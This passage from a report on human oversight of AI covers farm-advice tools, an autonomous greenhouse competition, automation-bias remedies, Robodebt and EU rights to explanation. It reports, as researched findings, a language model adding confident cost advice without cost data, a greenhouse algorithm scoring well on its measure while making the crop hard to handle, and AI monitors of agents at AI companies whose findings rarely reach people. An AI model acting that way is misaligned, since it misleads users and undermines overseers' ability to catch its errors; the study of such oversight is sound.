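| None | $0 | 70% | 26% |

Each extra percentage point of accuracy made advisers about 4% more likely to choose a tool, but most still preferred a cheap tool or none. Advisers who distrusted AI recommendations or worried about usability were especially likely to avoid complex tools.

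The tools also differed in who owned the farm's data, which had been a concern in the focus groups that Zia and colleagues held beforehand. But the experiment reveals little about how advisers value control of data. The mid-priced tool always gave ownership to the company alone, and the most expensive one always shared it with the user, so the effect of the data terms is hard to separate from that of the tools' other features. An adviser's ability to edit a recommendation before passing it on matters more for oversight than data ownership, but the tools did not differ in this respect, so the experiment doesn't show what advisers would pay for it.

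In a Spanish study, Yáñez Serrano and colleagues attributed farmers' distrust of digital irrigation to the software. They interviewed 23 people involved in it in Andalusia and Catalonia, including farmers, developers, company representatives and researchers. According to UOC's *Farmers' mistrust challenges the digital revolution in irrigation*, a summary by the lead researchers' university, they concluded that the tools often fit local land and farming poorly. Some tools ignored what farmers knew from experience, and some relied on historical data that a changing climate had made unreliable. Farmers also mentioned technical failures, inaccurate readings, a lack of say in the design, and the suspicion that the technology mainly benefits large companies.

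A farmer who distrusts a tool because it misjudges local conditions is not showing algorithm aversion. The interviews make it plausible that tools do misjudge them, but the farmers' irrigation decisions weren't tested against the software's to see which were better. A grower who distrusts the software might have correctly noticed that a sensor is in an unusually wet corner of the field, or might prefer to irrigate as usual.

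### What do farmers want explained?

*Explainability Needs in Agriculture* (Girmay, Droste and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 40 German dairy farmers and interviews with eight of them. The farmers saw imaginary outputs about feeding, breeding and health, such as a warning that a cow had an udder infection, and chose between five explanations with different amounts of detail. The researchers sorted the farmers into five groups. One wanted little explanation, and another wanted full details of both the reasoning and the use of their data. Each group had only five to ten members, so their exact shares are not very informative.

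One group of farmers wanted explanations of automated advice on breeding and health, where they felt less sure of themselves, but not on feeding, which they already knew well. This preference is understandable but awkward for oversight, because farmers who know feeding well are the most likely to spot a bad reason for changing the feed, and they may be least able to judge explanations in the areas where they most want them.

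The people who write the software can also misjudge what farmers find useful. In Girmay and Möhrle's *Perspectives on Explanation Formats From Two Stakeholder Groups in Germany* (2025), 14 dairy farmers rated four ways to explain a warning of udder infection: a written statement, a list of rules, a comparison with the herd, and a chart of the cow's readings over time. Thirteen people from software companies then guessed how farmers would rate them. Six picked the rules as the best format for farmers, and only one picked the herd comparison. Farmers found the rules very clear, but many preferred the chart for making decisions, and many valued the herd comparison. No format was clearly the best, and several farmers wanted to switch between them.

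The chart is probably the best of the four for catching errors. One of the software providers pointed out that some cows always have slightly high readings. A fixed limit would flag these cows repeatedly, while a chart would show the farmer that their readings hadn't changed.

More detail doesn't always make advice better. Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, trained a model to predict rice yields from 66 yearly records of 28 fields on a Japanese farm. They gave a language model a SHAP chart of the factors behind the predictions and asked it to write recommendations for farmers. The language model then revised the recommendations ten times, running extra analyses as it did so. Twelve crop scientists scored all 11 versions without knowing the order. Scores rose by about a third, peaking after three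 or four revisions, but by the end had fallen below the first version's score.

The later versions were less concise. They also scored better on their treatment of costs, although the language model had no cost data. A farmer reading the tenth revision would have found more confident but unfounded financial advice. No farmers scored the recommendations and nobody tried them in a field, so the study measures how good the advice looked to experts.

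These studies measured what farmers and advisers would buy, trust or find clear. None of them gave farmers wrong advice and counted how many noticed. Evidence on how well farmers catch errors is thin, and much weaker than the evidence for clinicians or loan officers. Researchers could test this fairly easily by showing farmers photographs and soil readings from real fields, along with recommendations, a few of them deliberately wrong.

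### Can a farmer overrule a machine that acts?

A farmer can always ignore advice, but overruling a machine requires a working control and enough time to use it. China Daily's *Laser weed cutter set to slash need for herbicides* (2026) describes a self-propelled robot that finds weeds with AI and destroys them with lasers in milliseconds. At that speed, the farmer cannot veto individual shots and can only limit where the robot goes, stop it, or inspect its work afterwards.

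Inspection can reveal a weeding robot's mistakes if the farmer checks enough plants. If the robot wrongly destroys 1% of the crop, a farmer who checks 300 random planting spots has a 95% chance of finding at least one of those losses (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But a gap may also mean that a seed never sprouted, so the farmer should compare the result with a row the robot hasn't weeded.

Farmers probably want the power to overrule automated growing systems, but the surveys of German farmers and North American advisers don't show how strongly they want it. Both surveys were about tools that only give advice, which farmers can already reject.

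### Four greenhouse competitions

The most detailed evidence on automated growing systems comes from the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, which Wageningen University & Research has run four times in the Netherlands. Each team controls a greenhouse compartment remotely and tries to make the most profit from it. Over time, the organisers have made it harder for people to intervene.

| Edition | Could teams intervene? | Result |
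|---|---|---|
| 2018, cucumbers | Yes, though autonomy earned points | One of five teams beat the human growers |
| 2020, cherry tomatoes | Yes | All five teams beat the human growers |
| 2022, lettuce | With permission, for a fee | All teams grew lettuces that were too heavy |
| 2024, dwarf tomatoes | After two weeks, only in special cases, for a fee | All six algorithms made a profit but harvested late |

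In 2018, the teams controlled heating, vents, screens, lamps, carbon dioxide, humidity and irrigation in 96-square-metre compartments, with new data and settings every five minutes. They also sent greenhouse workers weekly pruning instructions. Hemming, Righini and colleagues (2020) report in *Remote control of greenhouse cucumber production with artificial intelligence* that three commercial growers ran a sixth compartment with an ordinary climate computer but chose its settings themselves.

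The winning team, Sonoma, produced 6% more top-grade cucumbers than the growers and made 17% more profit, largely by using much more artificial light. The growers had kept light levels low at first to prepare the plants for autumn. Simulations suggested that they would have earned more with Sonoma's lighting and crop management, so its advantage came from a better plan that people could have copied, not just from a computer's faster reactions.

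Another team, deep_greens, had a good harvest in the first weeks. In October, its remote connection failed and its plants got very little water for several days. The harvest dropped, and the team never caught up. Restoring the connection could not make up for the lost growth, so growers need an alarm that goes off long before the plants look unwell.

In 2020, all five teams made more profit than the growers, as Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues (2020) report in *Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses*. The growers made €3.10 per square metre, while the teams made between €3.19 and €6.86. The last team's lead was only nine cents, which could be luck because each team had only one compartment. The published profits also don't equal published income minus costs, but the growers still come last when profit is calculated that way.

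The competition compared growers with teams of experts helped by AI, and the paper states that "All teams used humans in the decision loop." The result suggests that such teams can do better than growers. It does not suggest that the software would have won alone, though it is often taken as a victory of machines over people.

Wageningen University & Research's *Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge 3rd Edition* gives fully automated control as the goal of the 2022 contest. The algorithms ran on a protected server, and a team that wanted to make an urgent fix had to ask permission and pay for access out of its profit. According to Urban Ag News' *Familiar face leads 'Team Koala' to win the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge*, the winners did this only once, to correct a small mistake. All the teams let their lettuces grow past the target of 250 grams, which took extra time and brought in no extra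 income.

*Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato* (Maree, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the strictest edition. Five teams and the organisers each wrote an algorithm, and no human growers took part for comparison. The teams could never visit their plants. They could change their software for about two weeks after planting. After that, they could only watch a dashboard showing the last two days of data. The organisers allowed interventions if the whole crop was at risk or if something outside a team's control had affected it. The penalty was €0.10 per pot, which was large compared with the teams' profits of €0.14 to €0.61 per pot before any penalty.

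The algorithms ran for more than two months without crashing. They kept running despite late data and lost sensors, partly because some teams had sent settings for several days ahead in case the connection failed. But one team, Trigger, controlled its watering with a scale that weighed some of the pots. Staff had instructions on how many pots to put on the scale each time they moved the plants further apart. The algorithm still misinterpreted the situation and stopped watering, and the team had to overrule it.

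Every compartment was also harvested 5 to 11 days too late. Maree and colleagues estimate that the best timing would have raised profit by 17% for the winner and 50% for the runner-up. Much of the lower fruit was hidden from the camera above the plants. Harvesting late was also safer than harvesting early, because a crop with too few red tomatoes earned nothing. A grower who could lift a few leaves might have corrected the timing, but the rules were designed to discourage interventions unless the whole crop was at risk, and a late harvest didn't put it at risk.

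Two teams got permission to harvest earlier than their algorithms had planned. Trigger said its software was misjudging the colour of the fruit. Tomatonuts moved its harvest forward by about ten days because it feared damage from whiteflies, although the organisers' pest experts didn't consider them a risk. Both crops were still at least five days late. The Tomatonuts override therefore seems to have moved the harvest closer to the right date, but for a doubtful reason, so it isn't simply a success or a failure of human oversight.

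The winning algorithm made almost twice as much profit as the runner-up, mainly by keeping the plants very close together. The plants stretched towards the light and became so tangled that staff struggled to move them. Dense planting also caused yellow leaves and thin, unstable stems in several compartments. The competition didn't deduct anything for these problems, so the algorithm could score well without avoiding them. A commercial grower would have to notice that the software was making the crop harder to handle, even while it did well on its own measure.

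People still did much of the work in this "autonomous" greenhouse. Staff spaced the plants, picked the fruit, looked for pests and decided how to control them. They also inspected the compartments regularly and repaired equipment when they noticed a fault or someone spotted odd data. Maree and colleagues say that a fully autonomous greenhouse would need to automate these checks as well. Until then, a grower who runs such a controller without staff would remove a safeguard that the experiment had.

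## Which ways of organising review help operators catch errors?

A hospital or lender can help operators catch more errors by choosing when they see the system's advice, which cases they check and how much time they get.

| Remedy | Intended effect |
|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the advice | The operator has an answer of their own to compare with the system's |
| Showing uncertainty | The operator looks harder at doubtful outputs |
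| A second model's check | Another model notices what the first got wrong |
| Sending only doubtful cases to people | Operators see fewer cases, and more of them contain errors |
| Training on known errors | Operators learn what the system's mistakes look like |
| Planted test cases | The deployer finds out what operators miss |
| Lighter workload | Operators have more time and attention for each case |

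### Judging before seeing the advice

*Cognitive forcing* means interrupting people so that they think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, provided early evidence that it works. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and replace it. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time and explained its suggestions. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others used one of three forcing designs: they answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

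| Correct ingredient chosen | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing designs raised accuracy by about 19 points when the AI was wrong, although people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that participants in the forcing designs were about five points less accurate when the AI was right. If people reacted the same way to a system that was right 95% of the time, forcing would lower their overall accuracy by almost four points (0.05 × 19 − 0.95 × 5 = −3.8).

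The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting. Participants found the forcing designs more complex and tended to prefer and trust the designs that protected them least from wrong advice.

Later results for answering first are less encouraging. Answering first did not protect the doctors who listened to heart sounds with a deteriorating AI. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians judged what was wrong with patients' voice boxes before a camera examination, then saw a card with an AI's assessment. Their accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8%, but the AI alone scored 71.4%. Of the 800 assessments, 402 were wrong at first. After seeing the card, the clinicians corrected only 99 of these and changed 43 right answers to wrong ones.

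People who have already given an answer seem reluctant to abandon it. *Beyond AI advice* analysed ten datasets from earlier experiments, including some on medical diagnosis and the detection of fake videos. When the AI was right and contradicted a person's answer, the person switched only 34% of the time. This reluctance was useful when the AI was wrong, because people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time.

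The same paper proposes avoiding this problem by having a person and the AI judge each case separately. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's advice breaks the tie. In a simulation using people's unaided answers, this method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than ordinary AI advice. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

The method was about 10 points more accurate when the AI was right and about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. If those differences held elsewhere, the method would be more accurate on average whenever the AI was right more than about 53% of the time. It therefore works well with a fairly reliable system but is a poor safeguard if that system starts to fail.

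Whether the operator or the AI answers first may matter less than supporters of either order assume. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but the physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Answering first may still help operators preserve their skill, and as Mitchell and colleagues point out, it leaves a record of what they thought. A hospital could use that record to notice when its doctors begin to disagree with the software more often.

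### Can a warning light tell operators where to look?

Operators could catch more errors if they knew which outputs to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested this with 72 physicians trained in using AI. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of these recommendations. About half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation.

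Three language models supplied the rating. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, each model would report its confidence in the recommendation, and the average would set the colour. The colour would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only if all three models reported 100% confidence.

Physicians who saw both a traffic-light cue and a general reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is one of the few remedies supported by a randomised trial, but the true benefit could be very small. The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues. Errors that researchers insert into otherwise sound advice may also be easier for other models to detect than the mistakes a model makes by itself.

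An average score also doesn't show how a green light affects operators when the recommendation is wrong. Earlier experiments give reason to worry that they will follow it anyway. A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of participants using an overconfident AI noticed the overconfidence. Participants using the overconfident AI followed its wrong advice 41% of the time, compared with 28% for those using a calibrated AI.

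Operators' confidence in themselves also affects whether they catch errors. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) found that showing the AI's confidence didn't improve how people relied on the AI, and that people rarely reached the right answer when neither their own confidence nor the AI's reflected actual accuracy. A doctor who wrongly feels sure of a diagnosis has little reason to question an AI output that supports it.

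Using several models protects against one model's overconfidence only if they make different mistakes. Suppose that two models each get 10% of yes-or-no cases wrong. If their errors were unrelated, the second model would miss 10% of the first one's errors. If their errors had a correlation of, say, 0.60, it would miss 64% of them:

0.10 + 0.60 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.64

If a person made errors just as often, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.40 with the first model's, they would be a more independent check but would still miss 46% of the model's mistakes.

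In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a researcher planted errors in code and analysis and had several models review the work. Their combined reviews found only 56.7% of the errors. A deployer that took a clean report from a second model as proof of correctness would miss many errors.

A second model may help more if it points the reviewer to evidence. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant doesn't respond. The assistant cited documents in the file, and reviewers who used it were faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate. On the most serious type of error, they became better both at rejecting invalid requests and at accepting valid ones, whereas a general increase in suspicion would have improved only the rejections.

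### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

With *selective review*, the system decides the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to a person. The deployer needs a rule for where to draw the line. Let *c* be the probability that the system is right about a case, *q* the probability that the answer will be right after a person reviews it, L the harm of a wrong answer and K the cost of a review. Review is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it costs:

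(q − c) × L > K

If a wrong answer costs a lender 1,000, a review costs 20 and reviewers get 90% of the cases they review right, the lender should send them every case that the system has less than an 88% chance of getting right. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a fuller version of this rule that also limits reviews to the number staff have time for.

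Suppose a lender's system is 95% accurate over 1,000 applications, with 98% accuracy on the 800 it is most confident about and 83% on the other 200. If the lender instead sends those 200 to officers who get 90% right, the number of correct answers rises from 950 to 964 (784 from the system and 180 from the officers).

Selective review also makes a mediocre reviewer more useful. The loan officer in the earlier example fixed 60% of the system's errors but overturned 10% of its right answers, which made a 95% accurate system worse. On these 200 applications, the same officer would fix about 20 errors and overturn about 17 right answers, a small improvement. The officer would also have more time for each file. Reviewing sixty files in an eight-hour day allows eight minutes for each, but if the system decides 80% of them, the officer can spend 40 minutes on each of the remaining twelve.

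The lender can easily lose this gain:

| Situation | Right among the 800 automatic decisions | Right among the 200 sent to officers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| System decides everything | 784 | 166 | 95.0% |
| Officers get 90% right | 784 | 180 | 96.4% |
| Tired officers get 80% right | 784 | 160 | 94.4% |
| System is as confident when wrong as when right; officers get 90% right | 760 | 180 | 94.0% |

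In the last row, the confidence scores are useless, so the officers effectively receive 200 random applications. The system would have got 190 of those right, ten more than the officers do, and 40 errors go through automatically instead of 16. The officers have done nothing wrong, and checking their work would not reveal the problem.

Real confidence scores are only moderately good at separating right answers from wrong ones. One measure is how often a system gives a right answer a higher score than a wrong one, where 50% is chance. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports 73% for the language model Sonnet and 68% for Gemini. The lender's hypothetical system would score about 75%, even if it labelled its answers only "confident" or "doubtful". In that study, sending cases to people or models according to their confidence brought little improvement on average.

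A system can also send too many cases for human review. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) tested software that classifies flaws in industrial surfaces and flags images for human review if its confidence is below 90%. The software flagged 237 of 270 images, although it had misclassified only two. Both errors were among the 237, but the system would save a factory little work.

Clinical tests of selective review have had mixed results. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied hospital clinicians using an AI that withheld its less certain predictions. Withholding them reduced the harm from wrong advice, but clinicians missed more of their patients' conditions. ESC Congress' *Clinicians need to review only half of LLM outputs* (2026) presented a randomised trial, SCOUT, in which reviewing half of a language model's outputs was enough to preserve diagnostic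 accuracy. That result supports using selective review to save doctors' time rather than to make diagnoses more accurate.

Deployers also need a way to find errors among the cases nobody reviews. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which examines AI in public services, notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, and that a score used to sort cases is not necessarily a tested measure of confidence. The lender could test its score by having officers check a random 50 of the 800 automatic decisions each month. At 98% accuracy, they would find one error on average, so finding five would be a strong sign that something had changed.

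*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a similar safeguard for SNAP, the US food-benefit programme. Reviewers checked cases an AI had flagged, and some unflagged cases could also get an ordinary review. When the researchers made the AI worse at detecting errors, 25 jurisdictions still met the payment-error target with both kinds of review, compared with 17 with AI flags alone. The combination was more vulnerable to reviewers failing to correct flagged errors, because nobody checked those cases again.

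### Training on known errors and planting new ones

General training in AI doesn't seem to be enough. The 44 physicians in the earlier trial by Qazi and colleagues had taken a 20-hour course, and planted errors still lowered their scores. The average drop may understate the harm to those who relied on the advice, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

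Training operators on the specific mistakes a system has made should help them catch similar ones if those mistakes have something in common, such as occurring on scans from one machine. A hospital could show its doctors 50 scans that the software misread, mixed with 50 it read correctly, and tell them the answer after each one. The trials of physicians trained to use AI didn't test this method.

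Operators may recognise an error without correcting it. In *EduPanel*, experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos agreed much less with planted errors than with correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings after seeing only 21% of the wrong outputs, hardly more than the 17% for correct outputs. Training should therefore include practice in correcting errors.

A deployer can plant known errors among real cases to find out how operators perform in normal work. It also needs to include answers known to be correct, because an operator who overrode everything would catch every planted error. It has to intercept the test cases before a planted refusal reaches a real applicant.

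Tests that use planted errors need more cases than a manager might expect. If an officer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. If the officer catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. Testing a whole team is therefore more practical than ranking its members.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that the results also apply only to errors like those someone thought to plant. An officer might catch every mistyped income but miss that a customer's record belongs to someone else.

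Few organisations seem to publish tests of how well their reviewers catch planted flaws. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) found no published test of this kind for the dedicated human safety reviewers at frontier AI companies. It reports that less than 0.01% of AI agents' activity at these companies reaches those reviewers, because other AI systems do most of the monitoring. It proposes measuring the share of flaws that both the AI monitors and the people miss, and the time between an agent's action and a person's repair.

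Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test case should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. They also suggest watching for operators whose reviews get shorter while their approval rate stays the same. But they warn that this is workplace surveillance, which managers could reuse to judge performance. Operators who know that the bank times their reviews can also just leave each file open longer.

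### Oversight as a job

There is less direct evidence than one might expect that a lighter workload helps operators catch errors. Rosbach and colleagues describe conflicting findings on whether time pressure increases automation bias, and suggest that the effect depends on the task. More time should help an officer who could telephone the applicant to check the system's output, but it can't help one who has nothing to check it against.

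Better software can also leave people with more errors to handle. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that approves products. If AI helps developers submit three times as many applications while better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half.

Having enough time doesn't by itself make people want to look for errors. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises, and each tutor had to read at least five of its conversations a week and comment on its behaviour. The tutors found the workload manageable but called the work "boring", "tedious" and "like a chore". One complained that it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons".

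The tutors mostly couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. The lecturer wanted to check the comments' quality before they affected students, so the researchers used the comments to change the assistant only once, in the ninth week. At the same time, the tutors got new tools. They liked a filter for choosing which conversations to read and a page for sharing odd ones with each other, but remained unsure whether their work mattered.

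They also disagreed about how the assistant should behave, and one tutor noticed that they had given opposite judgments in different conversations. Faas and colleagues argue that better software can reveal such disagreements but can't settle them, so someone with authority has to decide what counts as an error. The study had only eight participants, who used the new tools for about three weeks. It shows how oversight can become discouraging, but it can't show how much worse discouraged people are at oversight because it didn't measure how many errors participants caught.

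*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops in which twelve participants had less than 15 seconds for each test answer. Most still began by re-marking every answer themselves, which they found inefficient and frustrating. Participants wanted insight into the AI's decisions, a clear role, a meaningful contribution and contact with colleagues. Two of the four groups designed screens with no "accept" button for individual answers, so that overseers wouldn't feel obliged to judge each one.

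What participants chose to check could also make their corrections one-sided. One participant looked mainly at answers with full marks, which seemed efficient, but felt bad because any correction would lower a student's mark. Another looked for students the AI might have failed unfairly, and found the work more satisfying. If a deployer lets overseers choose their own cases, they may therefore find mostly the errors they like correcting.

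Operators also need the authority to act on what they find. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody review outputs they would benefit from approving, and that deployers drop targets that reward speed over scrutiny. For instance, a bank that judges officers by how many files they complete penalises those who take the time to check something by phone.

Feedback on individual decisions can improve later ones. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* found that clinicians who had AI Consult at the Kenyan clinics gradually triggered fewer red alerts on their first attempt, which suggests they had learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool flagged them. But the alerts were based on the AI's own assessment, so the clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that didn't trigger them. Telling clinicians later whether their patients recovered would give them feedback that didn't depend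 on that assessment.

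## How can operators and affected people contest an output?

The person a decision is about often knows things that its reviewers don't. A loan applicant knows that the late payment on file isn't theirs, and a benefit claimant knows which months they worked. To get a wrong decision corrected, they have to complete several steps:

1. They learn that software played a part in the decision.
2. They obtain the reasons and the data behind it.
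3. They state what is wrong and support it with evidence.
4. They reach a reviewer who has the power to change the result.
5. They receive an answer that deals with their point.

A further step is up to the organisation, which has to correct the same fault for everyone else it affected.

Most wronged applicants may not complete all five steps. If 80% of those who reached each step completed it, only 33% would get a proper answer (0.8⁵). People who never learn that software was involved won't appear in complaint statistics, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that a system is accurate.

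### What is the dispute about?

The evidence a person needs, and the reviewer who can help, depend on what they are disputing.

| Dispute about | Example | What could settle it | Who can change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact | The late payment was another customer's | Bank statements | Whoever keeps the record |
| The model's inference | The baker's income did fall, but only because the oven broke | Evidence about this one case | An officer who can override |
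| The rule | The lender refuses everyone with a risk above 20% | An argument about law or policy | Managers, courts or lawmakers |
| Using an algorithm at all | A claimant objects to software judging who might be a fraudster | An argument about law or policy | Managers, courts or lawmakers |

Disputes about facts are the easiest, because the reviewer doesn't have to understand the model. Disputes about inferences are harder, because the model may be accurate overall and still wrong about a particular applicant. If it correctly gives a group of loan applicants a 34% risk of default, 66% of them would repay. A refused applicant can't prove that they belong to the 66%, and can only offer information that the model lacked.

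An officer who handles complaints usually can't change the rule behind an output, however good the argument against it. If the complaint form only lets people report which of their details are incorrect, they can't use it to challenge the rule. The form can also make a faulty rule look like thousands of separate disagreements about facts, as happened in Australia.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme popularly known as "Robodebt" to reclaim benefits it believed it had overpaid. Software compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency, Centrelink, with the income in their tax records. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records gave only totals for longer periods, often a whole year. When the two sources disagreed and the person didn't supply fortnightly figures, the software spread the tax-record total evenly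 over the period it covered.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, A$26,000 in total, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year. Dividing A$26,000 by 26 makes it look as if they earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when they had no work. Under a simplified version of the real rules, the benefit is A$550 a fortnight, and each dollar of fortnightly income above A$150 reduces it by 50 cents.

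| Per fortnight on benefits | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$550 | 550 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$125 |
| Benefit paid | A$550 | A$550 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$425 |

Over 13 fortnights, the apparent debt is A$5,525, although the person reported everything honestly and owes nothing. The government also added a 10% recovery fee to many debts, which would be A$552.50 here. Averaging gives the right answer if income is steady, but people who move on and off benefits are especially likely to have uneven incomes.

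The scheme also made claimants prove, in practice, that they owed nothing, although the law required the government to have grounds for claiming a debt. Previously, staff would usually investigate a mismatch and could require employers to hand over pay records. Under Robodebt, a letter told people to confirm or correct the tax figure online. Some had to find payslips from five or more years earlier, perhaps from an employer that no longer existed. If they couldn't, or didn't respond, the government used the average as evidence against them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2017 that the early letters didn't give the phone number of the team handling the reviews.

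Some people won their appeals, but this didn't stop the scheme. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt. The government neither challenged these rulings nor applied them to other claimants. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so the next person to appeal would not know about them. In 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, but Centrelink recalculated it as zero, leaving the court with no debt to rule on. In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government finally conceded that a debt based on averaging was invalid.

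By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the judge who approved a class-action settlement in 2021. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal" and that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the legislation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

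Anyone who knew Robodebt's method could have checked it with a calculator, so a more interpretable system would not have prevented the harm. Claimants had no reviewer who could reject the method for everyone, and the officials who had that power let it continue.

### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people some power to contest automated decisions. Under Article 22, a person has a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest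 the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must also contain suitable safeguards.

Lenders might try to use the word "solely" to avoid the rule, since they could have an employee approve each result. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, limited this option in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, saying they were trade secrets. It also argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

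If the court had accepted that argument, OQ might have had nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because it had decided nothing, and the lender couldn't have given one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU ruled on 7 December 2023 that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

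Credit scores remain lawful under the ruling if one of the exceptions applies. The ruling didn't set a threshold for strong reliance, so it isn't obvious how a court would classify the bankers at the German savings bank, whose advice differed from the AI's in 30% of cases. Still, a bank can no longer assume that having an employee at the end of the process keeps a score outside Article 22.

The CJEU then considered what an explanation has to contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough. The firm provided nothing more, yet the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that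 it had met its obligation.

There were also signs that the explanation was false. Dun & Bradstreet disclosed a score that rated CK's credit as very good, but it had actually profiled her as unable to afford €10 a month. A court-appointed expert concluded that CK needed the personal data used, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

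The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complex formula or describing every step is not enough. The CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

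A concise explanation might help CK argue her case, but she couldn't tell from it whether it was true. The CJEU's ruling on trade secrets may help, because an organisation that wants to withhold protected information must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't set a general rule excluding access to trade secrets. Having an authority or court review the information seems sensible, because few applicants could check a scoring formula themselves. But it works only if the authority has the staff and time to check. CK also had to wait more than five years after her first court victory for the CJEU's ruling, and few people would do that over a phone contract.

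The European Commission later proposed rewriting Article 22. A draft compromise between the member states appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups.

### When a person really did decide

Article 22 doesn't cover applicants whose files an officer properly considered with the help of AI advice. Some of them have a separate right under the EU AI Act's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024). They can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the applicant must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

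The right applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include assessing people's creditworthiness and their eligibility for public benefits. Software that reads medical scans is usually high-risk because it is part of a regulated product rather than because Annex III lists it, so most patients would not gain this right. Article 86 also does not give anyone a right to have the decision reviewed.

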